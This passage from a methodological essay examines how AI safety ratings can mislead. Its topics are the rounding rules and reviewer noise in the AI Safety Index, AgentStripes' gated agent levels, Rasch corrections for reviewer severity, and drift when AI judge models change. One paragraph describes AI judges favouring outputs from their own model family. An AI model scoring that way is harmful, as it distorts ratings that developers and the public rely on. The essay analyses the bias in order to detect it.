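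Larger differences are easier to detect. If the yearly rates were 1% and 10%, about 100 developer-years per grade would be enough, or roughly 20 years of data from nine companies. That might be enough to check whether an A differs from an F, but not whether a B differs from a B−. Rating bodies that use many fine grades claim a precision that outcomes could not confirm within any useful period.

Near misses, such as a safeguard failing without causing harm, offer a faster check. Suppose companies with a B had five a year and companies with a C had ten. If these occurred independently, a year of data from about five companies in each grade would reveal the difference. But near misses would need to predict serious incidents, and nobody has established that they do for AI developers. Companies would also have to look for them equally hard. A developer with good monitoring finds and reports more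 of its own failures, so a rating body that set its thresholds by the raw count could give the more careful company the lower grade.

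## Why a small change in score can change a grade

OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index and received a C+. In the summer 2026 edition it scored 2.28, a drop of less than 1% of the 4.3-point scale, and received a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much between the same editions, from 2.08 to 2.01, and it kept its C. Any threshold between grades separates some nearly equal scores. How much this matters depends on how the rating body turns scores into letters and on how far scores move when conduct stays the same.

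### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Seven reviewers graded six companies for the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). In the summer 2025 edition, six reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The number of indicators rose to 35 the following winter and 37 in summer 2026.

The Future of Life Institute has kept the same basic method in recent editions. It averages reviewers' letter grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. In winter 2025 it required at least three graders for a domain score, so a company's grade in a domain could depend on only three of the eight reviewers.

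| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **Reviewers** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
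| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's overall grade fell only slightly in the last edition because larger changes in individual domains nearly cancelled out. Reviewers lowered its grades in risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B−), and raised them in current harms (C− to C) and existential safety (D to D+). Readers who see only the overall letter can tell that OpenAI got slightly worse, but not that it improved in some domains.

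The scorecard has a downward arrow next to OpenAI's previous grade but none for Google DeepMind, which lost 0.07 points, or Alibaba Cloud, which lost 0.11. The arrows mark changes in letter grade, so they show which companies crossed a threshold, not whose scores changed most.

### The rounding rule

An average usually falls between two letters, so a rating body needs a rule for choosing one. The Future of Life Institute publishes the grade points for each letter, but its description of the grading process doesn't include such a rule. All 27 scores in the table are consistent with rounding down, which would mean a company receives the highest letter whose grade points it has reached. Based on these scores, the threshold for a C+ must be above 2.28 and no higher than 2.31, and the threshold for a D must be above 0.98 and no higher than 1.02. These narrow ranges include the usual American values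 of 2.3 and 1.0. The Institute also calls its scale one of "grade boundaries", which suggests that each value is a minimum.

The domain scores also seem to be rounded down to letters. Meta's six letters in summer 2026 are worth 1.05 points on average, but its overall score is 1.32. If the Institute had rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could have been about 1.26 at most with those letters. Rounding down allows a bigger gap because it can remove almost 0.7 points from a domain, the distance between an F and a D−. A reader who averaged Meta's printed letters would get a D instead of a D+.

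The summer 2026 report also gives two different grades for OpenAI's score of 2.28. It is a C on the scorecard and on the Future of Life Institute's website, but a C+ in the text of the results section. The C+ is probably a slip and not a sign of a second rule, such as rounding to the nearest grade, because the same passage gives Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, and rounding would make that a B−. Readers of the web edition cannot easily tell which grade is correct, because its note on grading lists only the values of whole letters, such as 3.0 for a B and 2.0 for a C.

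The choice of rule affects a large share of the grades. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise 14 of the 27 by one step, including six of the nine in summer 2026:

| Company | Score | Rounded down (published) | Rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
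| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of the edition's main findings depend on the rule for converting scores to letter grades. The Institute reports that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If the Institute rounded the same scores to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B− and only Mistral would fail.

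There are reasonable arguments for both rules. Rounding down gives each letter a clear minimum, which suits a safety rating if the rating body wants a company to earn a grade in full before receiving it. But it fits poorly with how the Institute converts grades to points. The Institute counts a reviewer's C+ as exactly 2.3, as if that were a typical C+ and not the lowest possible one. As a result, one reviewer who grades lower than the rest can bring a company down a step, but one who grades higher doesn't bring it up. Suppose six reviewers give a company a B− in a domain and the seventh gives it a C+. The average is (6 × 2.7 + 2.3) / 7 = 2.64, which rounds down to a C+, even though only one reviewer chose that grade. If six choose a C+ and one a B−, the average is 2.36 and the grade is again a C+.

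Rounding down also gives the grades unequal ranges. An F covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, about twice the range of most other grades. A company can get an A+ overall only if every reviewer gives it an A+ in every domain. A rating body should publish whichever rounding rule it chooses and keep to it, because changing the rule could raise or lower half the grades without any change in the companies' conduct.

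### How much of a change could be chance

Reviewers interpret the same evidence differently, so a different panel would produce a different score. The size of this variation in the AI Safety Index is unknown because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

Suppose each reviewer's overall grade for a company differs from the average of all possible reviewers by a typical amount (a standard deviation) of 0.5 points, which is between one and two grade steps. The standard error of the difference between two independent panels with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members is

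0.5 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With eight reviewers in winter 2025 and seven in summer 2026, two panels scoring the same conduct would typically differ by about 0.26, several times the 0.03 difference between OpenAI's two scores.

However, the panels were not independent, because six of the seven reviewers in summer 2026 had also been on the winter panel. A reviewer who is always strict lowers both scores, so the effect mostly cancels out of the difference. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who is strict in one domain is equally strict in the other five. If reviewers' deviations are unrelated across domains, averaging six domains removes more of the noise. The table shows how the standard error changes with these assumptions when every reviewer grades every domain.

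| | Same strictness in all domains | Unrelated across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Two entirely separate panels | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Six returning reviewers who apply exactly the same standard as before | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The actual standard error could lie outside this range if reviewers agree much more or much less than assumed, and it would be higher than the table suggests for domains that only a few reviewers grade. But even the lowest value in the table is larger than 0.03, and in that case almost all the noise comes from the two reviewers who left the panel and the one who joined. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore weak evidence that its conduct got worse. The drop in xAI's score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is at least twice the standard error in every cell of the table, so a change of reviewers alone is unlikely to explain it. The company's failure to return the survey may be part of the explanation.

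The same assumptions also determine how often a single edition would give a company the wrong grade. With seven reviewers, the standard error of one score is between 0.08 and 0.19, depending on whether reviewers who are strict in one domain are also strict in others. A company that deserves exactly 2.3, the threshold between C and C+, is about equally likely to get either grade, whatever the size of the noise. The size matters more for companies further from a threshold. A company that deserves 2.15, the middle of the C band, would get a different grade about 5% of the time with the smaller standard error and about 43% of the time with the larger one. With the larger error, two independent panels would give it the same grade in only about two of five cases.

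Finer grades require more precise scores. A plus or minus step on this scale is 0.3 or 0.4 points wide, and a panel of seven may or may not be able to distinguish adjacent steps. The Institute could check this using the grades it already has.

### Why compulsory requirements make grades less repeatable

The AI Safety Index averages everything, so one uncertain judgement moves the total only slightly. Compulsory indicators, often called gates, stop a company from offsetting a serious failure with good marks elsewhere, but they make grades less repeatable. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements of this effect. It grades AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools.

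AgentStripes assigns one released version of an agent to a level from 0 to 7 "stripes" in the following way:

1. Software compiles a case file of up to 90,000 characters from the agent's code and documentation.
2. Three language models act as judges. They rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run always stops eventually and whether risky actions wait for a person's approval. They abstain if the relevant material could be in a file they have not seen.
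3. The median becomes the rating for each capability, provided that at least two judges' ratings pass a set of automatic checks. Otherwise the capability counts as unassessed.
4. Fixed rules combine the ratings into a score out of 100, weighted by severity and by the strength of the evidence. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe.
5. Gates can then lower the result. If any of four basic capabilities is rated 0, the agent gets no stripes. If any of six safety capabilities is rated below 2, it gets at most one. To get more than two, it must demonstrate its safety behaviours in actual runs.

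Naik and colleagues applied this to 30 public agent projects. They used only code and documentation, which limited each project to two stripes. When a new panel judged the same case files, 27 of the 30 projects received the same level. For 22 projects, they could also compare two panels whose case files mostly differed because the software that compiled the files had changed between panels. The ratings still agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.812, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But only 11 of the 22 projects received the same level, and chance alone would have produced about ten matches because most projects were at one stripe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and gives 0 and 1 the same meanings, was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.42).

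The two results are compatible because alpha covers only the capabilities that both panels rated. The panels differed on 219 of 871 items, and on 116 of those, one panel gave a rating and the other left the item unassessed. Alpha excludes these 116 items as missing data, but they can still affect the level. An unassessed gate makes the level uncertain, and AgentStripes reports the lower end of the possible range as its main result. All nine projects that received zero stripes in the main assessment did so because of missing evidence, and none of them had a basic capability rated 0. In three cases, the judges could not tell whether anyone else could run the agent, because the case file included only the first 6,000 characters of the project's introductory file and the instructions came later.

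Even without missing evidence, gates magnify small disagreements. Consider an agent that really does meet all six safety requirements, and suppose a panel wrongly fails it on each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Two panels will agree on any one requirement about 90% of the time. The probability that a panel passes the agent on all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the two panels will agree on the overall result only

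0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 61%

of the time. Each additional requirement gives the panels another opportunity to disagree about the result.

A gate also gives a single rating much more influence. If a judge panel lowers a safety capability from 2 to 1 based on code, the AgentStripes score falls by only about one point out of 100, but the agent can drop from two stripes to one. In the main assessment, nine of the one-stripe results depended on a single safety rating that was too low.

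Gates make a grade less sensitive to other choices. Naik and colleagues varied the weights and similar settings at random 2,000 times. The number of stripes earned by the score alone changed for a median of nine projects, but the final level never changed for more than one. However, moving the safety gate from a rating of 2 to a rating of 1 changed 13 of the 30 levels. A rating body with gates can therefore worry less about exact weights, but has to be far more careful about the few items that decide the grade.

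These figures may not apply directly to ratings of AI companies, because the 30 projects are pieces of software, the judges were all models from one family, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing results. The revisions raised the number of projects with zero stripes from none to nine, mostly because of a new rule for unassessed gates. The comparison of 22 projects also changed both the panel and the case file. But when two panels judged eight projects using identical case files, all eight levels matched, so most of the disagreement probably came from the evidence.

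The same problem could easily arise with developers. Suppose a rating body gives no company more than a C unless outside experts test its models before release. One year a company describes such tests in its survey response, and the next year it does not respond. Reviewers could agree on everything they can see and still produce grades two steps apart. A rating body can reduce this risk by collecting evidence on compulsory items first, and by reporting "could not be determined" separately from "failed". AgentStripes separates the two by publishing a range of levels, and under its rules a stripe count without the range is not a result.

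### Intervals and published scores

A rating body could publish an interval with each score to show how much the score might have differed with other reviewers. If seven reviewers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval is about ±0.46, assuming each reviewer is equally strict in all domains. OpenAI's 2.28 would then have an interval from 1.82 to 2.74, which includes grades from C− to B−. For a single domain with three graders, the interval would be ±1.24, more than a whole letter grade in either direction. Intervals this wide would show that the plus and minus signs mean very little, while much narrower ones would be good evidence that the panel's scores are precise enough to justify the signs.

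The Institute could calculate such intervals without revealing who gave which grade. It could also publish the average change between editions among reviewers who graded the same company and domain both times, which removes much of the effect of a new panel. Models of reviewer severity can refine this estimate. But an interval based on disagreement among reviewers does not cover mistakes they all share. If a company's report is misleading and every reviewer believes it, the score may be wrong even though the interval is narrow.

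Printing the score beside the letter is simpler, and the Institute already does this for the overall grade, so readers can see that OpenAI lost 0.03 points. The Institute prints only letters for the six domains, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's fall from a B to a C+ in risk assessment reflects a large or small change in score. Publishing the domain scores would fix that with almost no extra work.

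News reports can easily leave out the scores behind the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic had received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind look equal by grade, but their scores are 0.27 apart, nine times the change that lowered OpenAI from a C+ to a C. A law or contract that requires "at least a C+" would also ignore that difference. Publishing scores therefore helps careful readers but does little for anyone who uses only the letter grades.

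### Changing a letter only after a margin

A rating body can make letter grades more stable by changing a company's grade only when its score has passed a threshold by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, a company with a C would need 2.4 to move up to a C+, and a company with a C+ would keep it until its score fell to 2.2. The table applies this rule to the seven companies that have been in the index since summer 2025, starting with the grades they received then.

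| Company | Scores (July 2025, December 2025, July 2026) | Published letters | Letters with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64, 2.67, 2.66 | C+, C+, C+ | C+, C+, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10, 2.31, 2.28 | C, C+, C | C, C, C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76, 2.08, 2.01 | C−, C, C | C−, C−, C− |
| Meta | 1.06, 1.10, 1.32 | D, D, D+ | D, D, D |
| xAI | 1.23, 1.17, 0.65 | D, D, F | D, D, D− |
| Z.ai | 0.62, 1.12, 0.88 | F, D, D− | F, D, D− |
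| DeepSeek | 0.37, 1.02, 0.47 | F, D, F | F, D−, F |

Letter changes fall from nine to five, and OpenAI's brief C+ disappears. But Google DeepMind would still have a C− after two editions above 2.0, while a new company with the same score of 2.01 would get a C. A letter would then depend on a company's previous grade as well as its present conduct, so the rating would not be stable in the sense defined earlier. Meta's improvement of 0.22 points, which may well be real, would not change its letter.

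Credit rating agencies accept a similar trade-off. *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken, 2004) compared agencies' ratings with ratings predicted from borrowers' financial data. It found that agencies tend to change a rating only once it differs from the predicted one by more than a certain amount, and then move it only part of the way. This keeps ratings stable, but investors wait longer for a rating that matches the borrower's condition.

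A margin could delay an AI developer's downgrade for a long time. Suppose a company has a C+ with a score of 2.35, and its worsening conduct lowers the score by 0.1 points per edition. Without a margin, it drops to a C in the next edition, at 2.25. With a margin of 0.1, it drops one edition later, at 2.15. With a margin of 0.3, it keeps the C+ until its score reaches 1.95, three editions later than without a margin. Because the index comes out twice a year, that is a delay of 18 months, long enough for a developer to release several new models. A sudden collapse in the score would lower the grade even with a wide margin, so the delay mainly protects companies that get worse gradually.

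A small margin also prevents fewer chance grade changes than it might seem to. If the standard error of a score is 0.19, a company that deserves exactly 2.3 and currently has a C still has about a 30% chance of reaching 2.4 by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a margin of about 0.31, which is as wide as the C band. If the margin has to be that wide, the rating body would do better to use fewer, wider grades.

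A rating body could apply the margin only to upgrades, since a late downgrade leaves people trusting a company that no longer deserves it. A company would then have to exceed the threshold by the full margin to gain a grade, but would lose one as soon as its score fell below the threshold. This would bias grades downward. With the same noise and a margin of 0.1, a company that deserves a score of exactly 2.3 would have the lower grade about 63% of the time instead of half. Companies could fairly object to this unless the rating body announced the rule in advance.

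For the AI Safety Index, a small margin for changing the letter grade would probably work better than a large one, provided the score is published promptly and displayed prominently. Readers who need early warning could follow the score, while changes as small as OpenAI's would be less likely to affect those who attach consequences to the letter. The Institute could base the margin on the measured disagreement among its reviewers, and review a company's grade immediately after a serious incident, even if the score hasn't crossed the margin.

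## Changes in the strictness of human reviewers and AI judges

Norland, the invented developer from the first section, lost 2 points because a stricter reviewer joined the panel. A company can also lose points when the same reviewers become stricter, for example after a serious accident elsewhere in the industry. Researchers in educational testing call a reviewer's tendency to grade low or high "severity". They have spent decades measuring it and correcting exam scores for it, and their methods also apply to AI models used as judges.

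### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It explains each score by the developer's quality, the difficulty of the indicator, the reviewer's severity and the step from one score to the next. If reviewers score every indicator from 0 to 4, then for developer *n*, indicator *i* and reviewer *j*,

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ*ₙ − *δ*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ − *τ*ₖ

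*P*ₖ is the probability that the reviewer gives score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. The left side is the log-odds of the higher score over the lower one, which is zero when the two are equally likely. On the right, *θ*ₙ is the developer's quality, *δ*ᵢ is the difficulty of the indicator, *α*ⱼ is the reviewer's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*.

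If a developer has a quality of 1.0, an indicator has a difficulty of 0.2, a reviewer has a severity of 0.3 and the step from a 2 to a 3 is 0.5, the log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The reviewer is equally likely to give either score. For a reviewer with a severity of 1.3, the log-odds are −1, so a reviewer who gives one of these two scores will give a 3 only about 27% of the time.

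The model subtracts a reviewer's severity equally from every developer's quality, so severity cancels out when the same reviewer grades two developers, which makes it possible to correct for severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same equation to human and AI graders of text summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which also applies Rasch models to AI evaluation, treats a poor fit as information about the items or the raters and warns against adjusting the model until the misfit disappears. For example, the grades of a reviewer who is harsher towards one company than towards others would not fit the equation, and a rating body should want to know about that.

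### Correcting for a replaced reviewer

An invented example on a 100-point scale shows how the correction works. Ruth, Sam and Tess grade three companies in the first year. Uwe then replaces Tess, a lenient grader.

| Company | Year 1: Ruth, Sam, Tess | Average | Year 2: Ruth, Sam, Uwe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 70, 66, 80 | 72 | 70, 66, 62 | 66 |
| Brightwater | 60, 56, 70 | 62 | 63, 59, 55 | 59 |
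| Calder | 50, 46, 60 | 52 | 50, 46, 42 | 46 |

All three averages fell, but Ruth and Sam, who graded in both years, gave Arden and Calder the same scores as before and raised Brightwater's by 3 points.

To correct the averages, the rating body puts every score on one reviewer's scale, for example Ruth's. Sam always scores 4 points below Ruth, Tess scored 10 above her and Uwe scores 8 below her, so the body adds 4 to Sam's scores, subtracts 10 from Tess's and adds 8 to Uwe's. Arden then averages 70 in both years, Calder averages 50 in both, and Brightwater rises from 60 to 63. Replacing Tess with Uwe had lowered one of each developer's three scores by 18 points, and therefore each uncorrected average by 6, which made Brightwater appear to decline when it had improved.

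The difference between two reviewers varies from company to company, so the model estimates the differences that best fit all the scores. With few companies, these estimates are rough. If each score contains a random error of about 5 points, the estimated difference between two reviewers who both grade nine companies has a standard error of 5 × √(2/9), or about 2.4 points. That is precise enough to correct for an 18-point difference but not for a 2-point one.

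The correction also assumes that Ruth and Sam have not become stricter or more lenient. If both had become 5 points stricter, the corrected ratings would make it look as if the companies had got worse. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the assumption, common in models of this type, that a rater's severity does not depend on the order in which the rater grades. Some newer models allow severity to shift, but they still need something unchanged, such as an old case file that the reviewers grade again, to distinguish a stricter panel from worse companies.

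If the rating body replaces the whole panel and nobody regrades an old file, the scores cannot be corrected for a change in strictness. Suppose the average falls by 6 points. The companies may have become 6 points worse, the new panel may be 6 points stricter, or both may have changed. In the equation, adding the same number to every developer's quality and every reviewer's severity in the second year leaves every predicted score unchanged. More companies or more reviewers would not help. The body could still compare companies within the second year, but it could not say whether any of them had improved. An analyst could get an answer by assuming that the two panels are equally strict, but could not check that assumption from the scores.

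The overlap can be indirect. If Ruth has graded with Sam, and Sam with Uwe, the model can compare Ruth with Uwe. Most of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers return from one edition to the next, so the Institute could make this correction with the grades it already has. But each reviewer grades only some domains, so the Institute would have to check that shared domains link the whole panel, directly or through other reviewers.

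### An improvement that a new reviewer hid

*Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 working paper by Zhang and Esposito, measured this effect in the evaluation of Zara, a commercial AI agent. Zara conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. They checked for nine groups of problems, such as slow responses and frozen video, and the researchers averaged the results into an index. The study is preliminary and concerns interview quality, not safety, but a panel that grades AI developers could have the same problem.

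Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. The two overlapped in nine batches, so Zhang and Esposito could compare their scores for the same agent over the same period. Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower. The reviewer predicted an interview's score much better than its date did. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

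To separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent, the researchers fitted a regression with one term for each batch and one for each reviewer. The reviewer terms accounted for differences in severity, and each batch term estimated the average score reviewer A would have given that batch. They then smoothed the batch estimates to reduce noise.

The adjustment changed the conclusion. The raw scores were almost flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month, and a manager who looked only at the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering work had achieved nothing. The adjusted trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month, and the smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, gave a similar trend of 0.124.

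Reviewer B's severity relative to A depended on what they were rating. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on slow responses but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation, and the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them less often than A in the same batches. Reviewers seem to differ most when judging matters of degree. In a safety rating, they would probably agree on whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy but disagree on whether it is adequate. A rating body should therefore estimate severity separately for each kind of indicator.

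The adjusted trend depends on assumptions that the study could check only in part. The gap between reviewers A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain, so a constant correction is only approximate. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, their scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. The mix of job candidates also changed. Customer support records offer some independent evidence for the direction of the trend, but not its exact size. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues.

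### How strict AI judges are

AILuminate and AgentStripes already rely on AI models to classify answers or score evidence, because people could not grade that much material at a reasonable cost. AI judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the strictest judge's, but all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge puts essays in roughly the right order, so a rating body that chose its judge by correlation would not notice the difference in severity. On English essays, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human graders.

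Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces random variation, but if the judge is 100 points too strict, the average will be too. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's scores were further from a trained grader's scores than a second trained grader's were.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports better results, but against a lower standard. On essays by school pupils, GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than that of a small group of non-experts, whose error was 16% of the scale. The models tested are now old, so current judges may do better. The prompt also made a large difference. On 596 answers to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 with a simple rubric had an error 25 percentage points below that of a baseline judge. With an automatically optimised prompt, its error was 13 points above the baseline.

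A changed prompt can also shift scores in one direction. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores for text summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. The summaries and the judge were the same, but someone who saw only the scores might have thought the system producing the summaries had got worse.

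### What happens when the judge's model changes

Rating bodies often use an AI judge through an online service, whose provider can replace the model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible case. Researchers ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. Their measure of the judge's influence on the AI agents it graded averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. They confirmed that the procedure and the model's name were the same and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. This is an inference from a single case, and an undetected technical fault could also have produced the identical zeros.

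Announced updates to an AI judge provide much stronger evidence, because researchers can give the same material to the old and new versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) does this with submissions to a machine learning conference, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) does it with research proposals.

| Study | Material | Change of judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
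| Sunkavalli | Essays, 0–1,000 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter |
| Sunkavalli | Essays, 0–1,000 points | Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
| Guo | Conference papers | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points |
| Guo | Conference papers | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Share rated acceptable fell by 53 percentage points |
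| Zhang and Yang | Research proposals | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient |
| Zhang and Yang | Research proposals | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |

Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, and a rating body cannot correct for an update by assuming they are. In Guo's tests, changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the old and new versions was at least 43 points.

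A judge can become stricter without becoming worse. Guo took critiques that the two Opus versions had written of the same papers, removed all scores and recommendations, and had another company's model, GPT-6.1 Sol, score them. It rated over a third of the papers acceptable based on the older version's critiques and 1% based on the newer version's. When rewritten in neutral language, the newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older ones 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's weaknesses and 87% of the older version's. Much of the added strictness thus seems to come from listing more faults, most of them apparently real. Such a judge might improve a safety rating, but a developer's lower score would not mean that its systems had become less safe.

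The test also helps to rule out another explanation, that each version prefers its own writing. Dev and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges. It is a particular problem in safety ratings because the companies that make the best judges are often the ones being graded. If a judge adds 4 points to the score of any system from its own model family, and the rating body replaces it with a competitor's model that has the same bias, the first company loses 4 points and the second gains 4. The average across all companies stays the same, so a check on average severity would miss the change. A rating body can look for this bias by having judges from several companies score the same answers and checking whether each gives unusually high scores to its own family.

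Zhang and Yang argue that the right response to an update depends on what changed. If all scores rise or fall but stay in the same order, the rating body can convert old scores to the new scale. If the judge now ranks cases differently, no conversion can restore the old order, and the body has to rescore the old cases with the new judge. If the judge gives nearly every case the same score, the body should not use it. Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading only its comments might not have noticed that its scores had become almost useless.

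### Unchanged case files and double grading

The most direct way to detect a change in strictness is to have reviewers grade some old case files again in each round. If the evidence and instructions are the same but the scores are lower, the reviewers have become stricter. The rating body should mix these files in with the new ones without labeling them, since reviewers who know they are being tested may grade differently.

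This is difficult with AI developers because a reviewer would quickly recognise last year's file on OpenAI, even without the name. Invented companies with realistic documents would avoid the problem. AI judges can recognise material too. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 published papers it reported recognising, compared with about 5 expected acceptances. A rating body should therefore keep its test files unpublished.

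The smaller the change the body wants to detect, the more files it needs. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100. Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of files needed. A body that regrades only nine company files will miss modest changes. If a reviewer's second grade for a file typically differs from the first by one grade step (about 0.3 points), the body could reliably detect only an average shift of about one step or more.

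For automated systems that grade continuously, Li tested a monitor that regrades human-labelled cases alongside new ones. With 200 labelled cases, and one regraded for every five new items, it detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labelled cases, and one regraded for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When nothing had changed, a common method that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the first dataset. Li's monitor avoids this by using a test designed for repeated checks.

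The measured difference in strictness also depends on which cases are used. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of test cases that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader set, where the difference could have been due to chance. A rating body that corrected all its scores by 0.30 would have overcorrected.

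Even a good correction mainly removes a judge's average bias. At a pass mark of 600, one of Sunkavalli's strictest judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibrating the judge with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. A rating body that corrected its judges this way could still put many developers on the wrong side of a grade threshold.

Double grading lets evaluators compare reviewers within a round. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two people score part of every batch, that at least one reviewer work on all batches, and that evaluators estimate reviewer effects before reporting any trend. They apply the same rule to AI judges, counting each version as a separate rater. When a body replaces its AI judge, the old and new versions should therefore score the same cases for at least one edition.

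### Frozen judges and complete records

A rating body can avoid updates altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. It then controls the weights, the prompt and the settings. It has less control when it uses a provider's online service, and the provider can withdraw the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the study's Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

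A rating body that uses an AI judge should record the exact model version, prompt, settings and date with every score. For human reviewers, it can record an anonymous but permanent identifier. It also needs to record the version of the policy that defines acceptable conduct. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes that AI judges score recommendations in fields such as medicine and finance against the applicable policy documents, and acknowledges that the scores may stop tracking good outcomes if a policy is out of date. If a rating body bans a type of answer in June, a system that gave such answers in both May and July will appear to get worse. Readers can see why if the policy version is listed with each score. If the body has also kept the answers, it can rescore the May answers under the June policy.

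### When a consistent judge becomes wrong

A frozen judge applies the same rules to every system, but it can miss new kinds of harm as systems change. Suppose a judge built for chatbots catches 95% of the harmful answers it was designed to find. AI agents then begin to cause harm through the tools they use while describing their actions in harmless language, and the judge catches only 20% of these cases. Suppose also that 2% of a system's outputs are harmful in each of two years. If all of the harm in the first year is of the old kind, the judge reports a rate of 1.9%. If half of the harm in the second year is of the new kind, it reports 1.15%. The system appears about 40% safer, although it causes as much harm as before.

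Regrading old case files would not expose this error, because those files contain only the old kind of harm, and the judge still catches 95% of it. Li makes the related point that human labels on old cases can become outdated when the quality standard itself changes, and evaluators then have to refresh them.

Similarly, during several weeks of pre-release testing of Zara, the reviewers' overall impression of the agent dropped from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on the nine technical categories barely moved. The reviewers had noticed a problem that the checklist did not cover. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a technical form should also include an overall judgement. The overall impression score was the least standardised item on the form, so a rating body that wanted only consistent scores might well have removed it.

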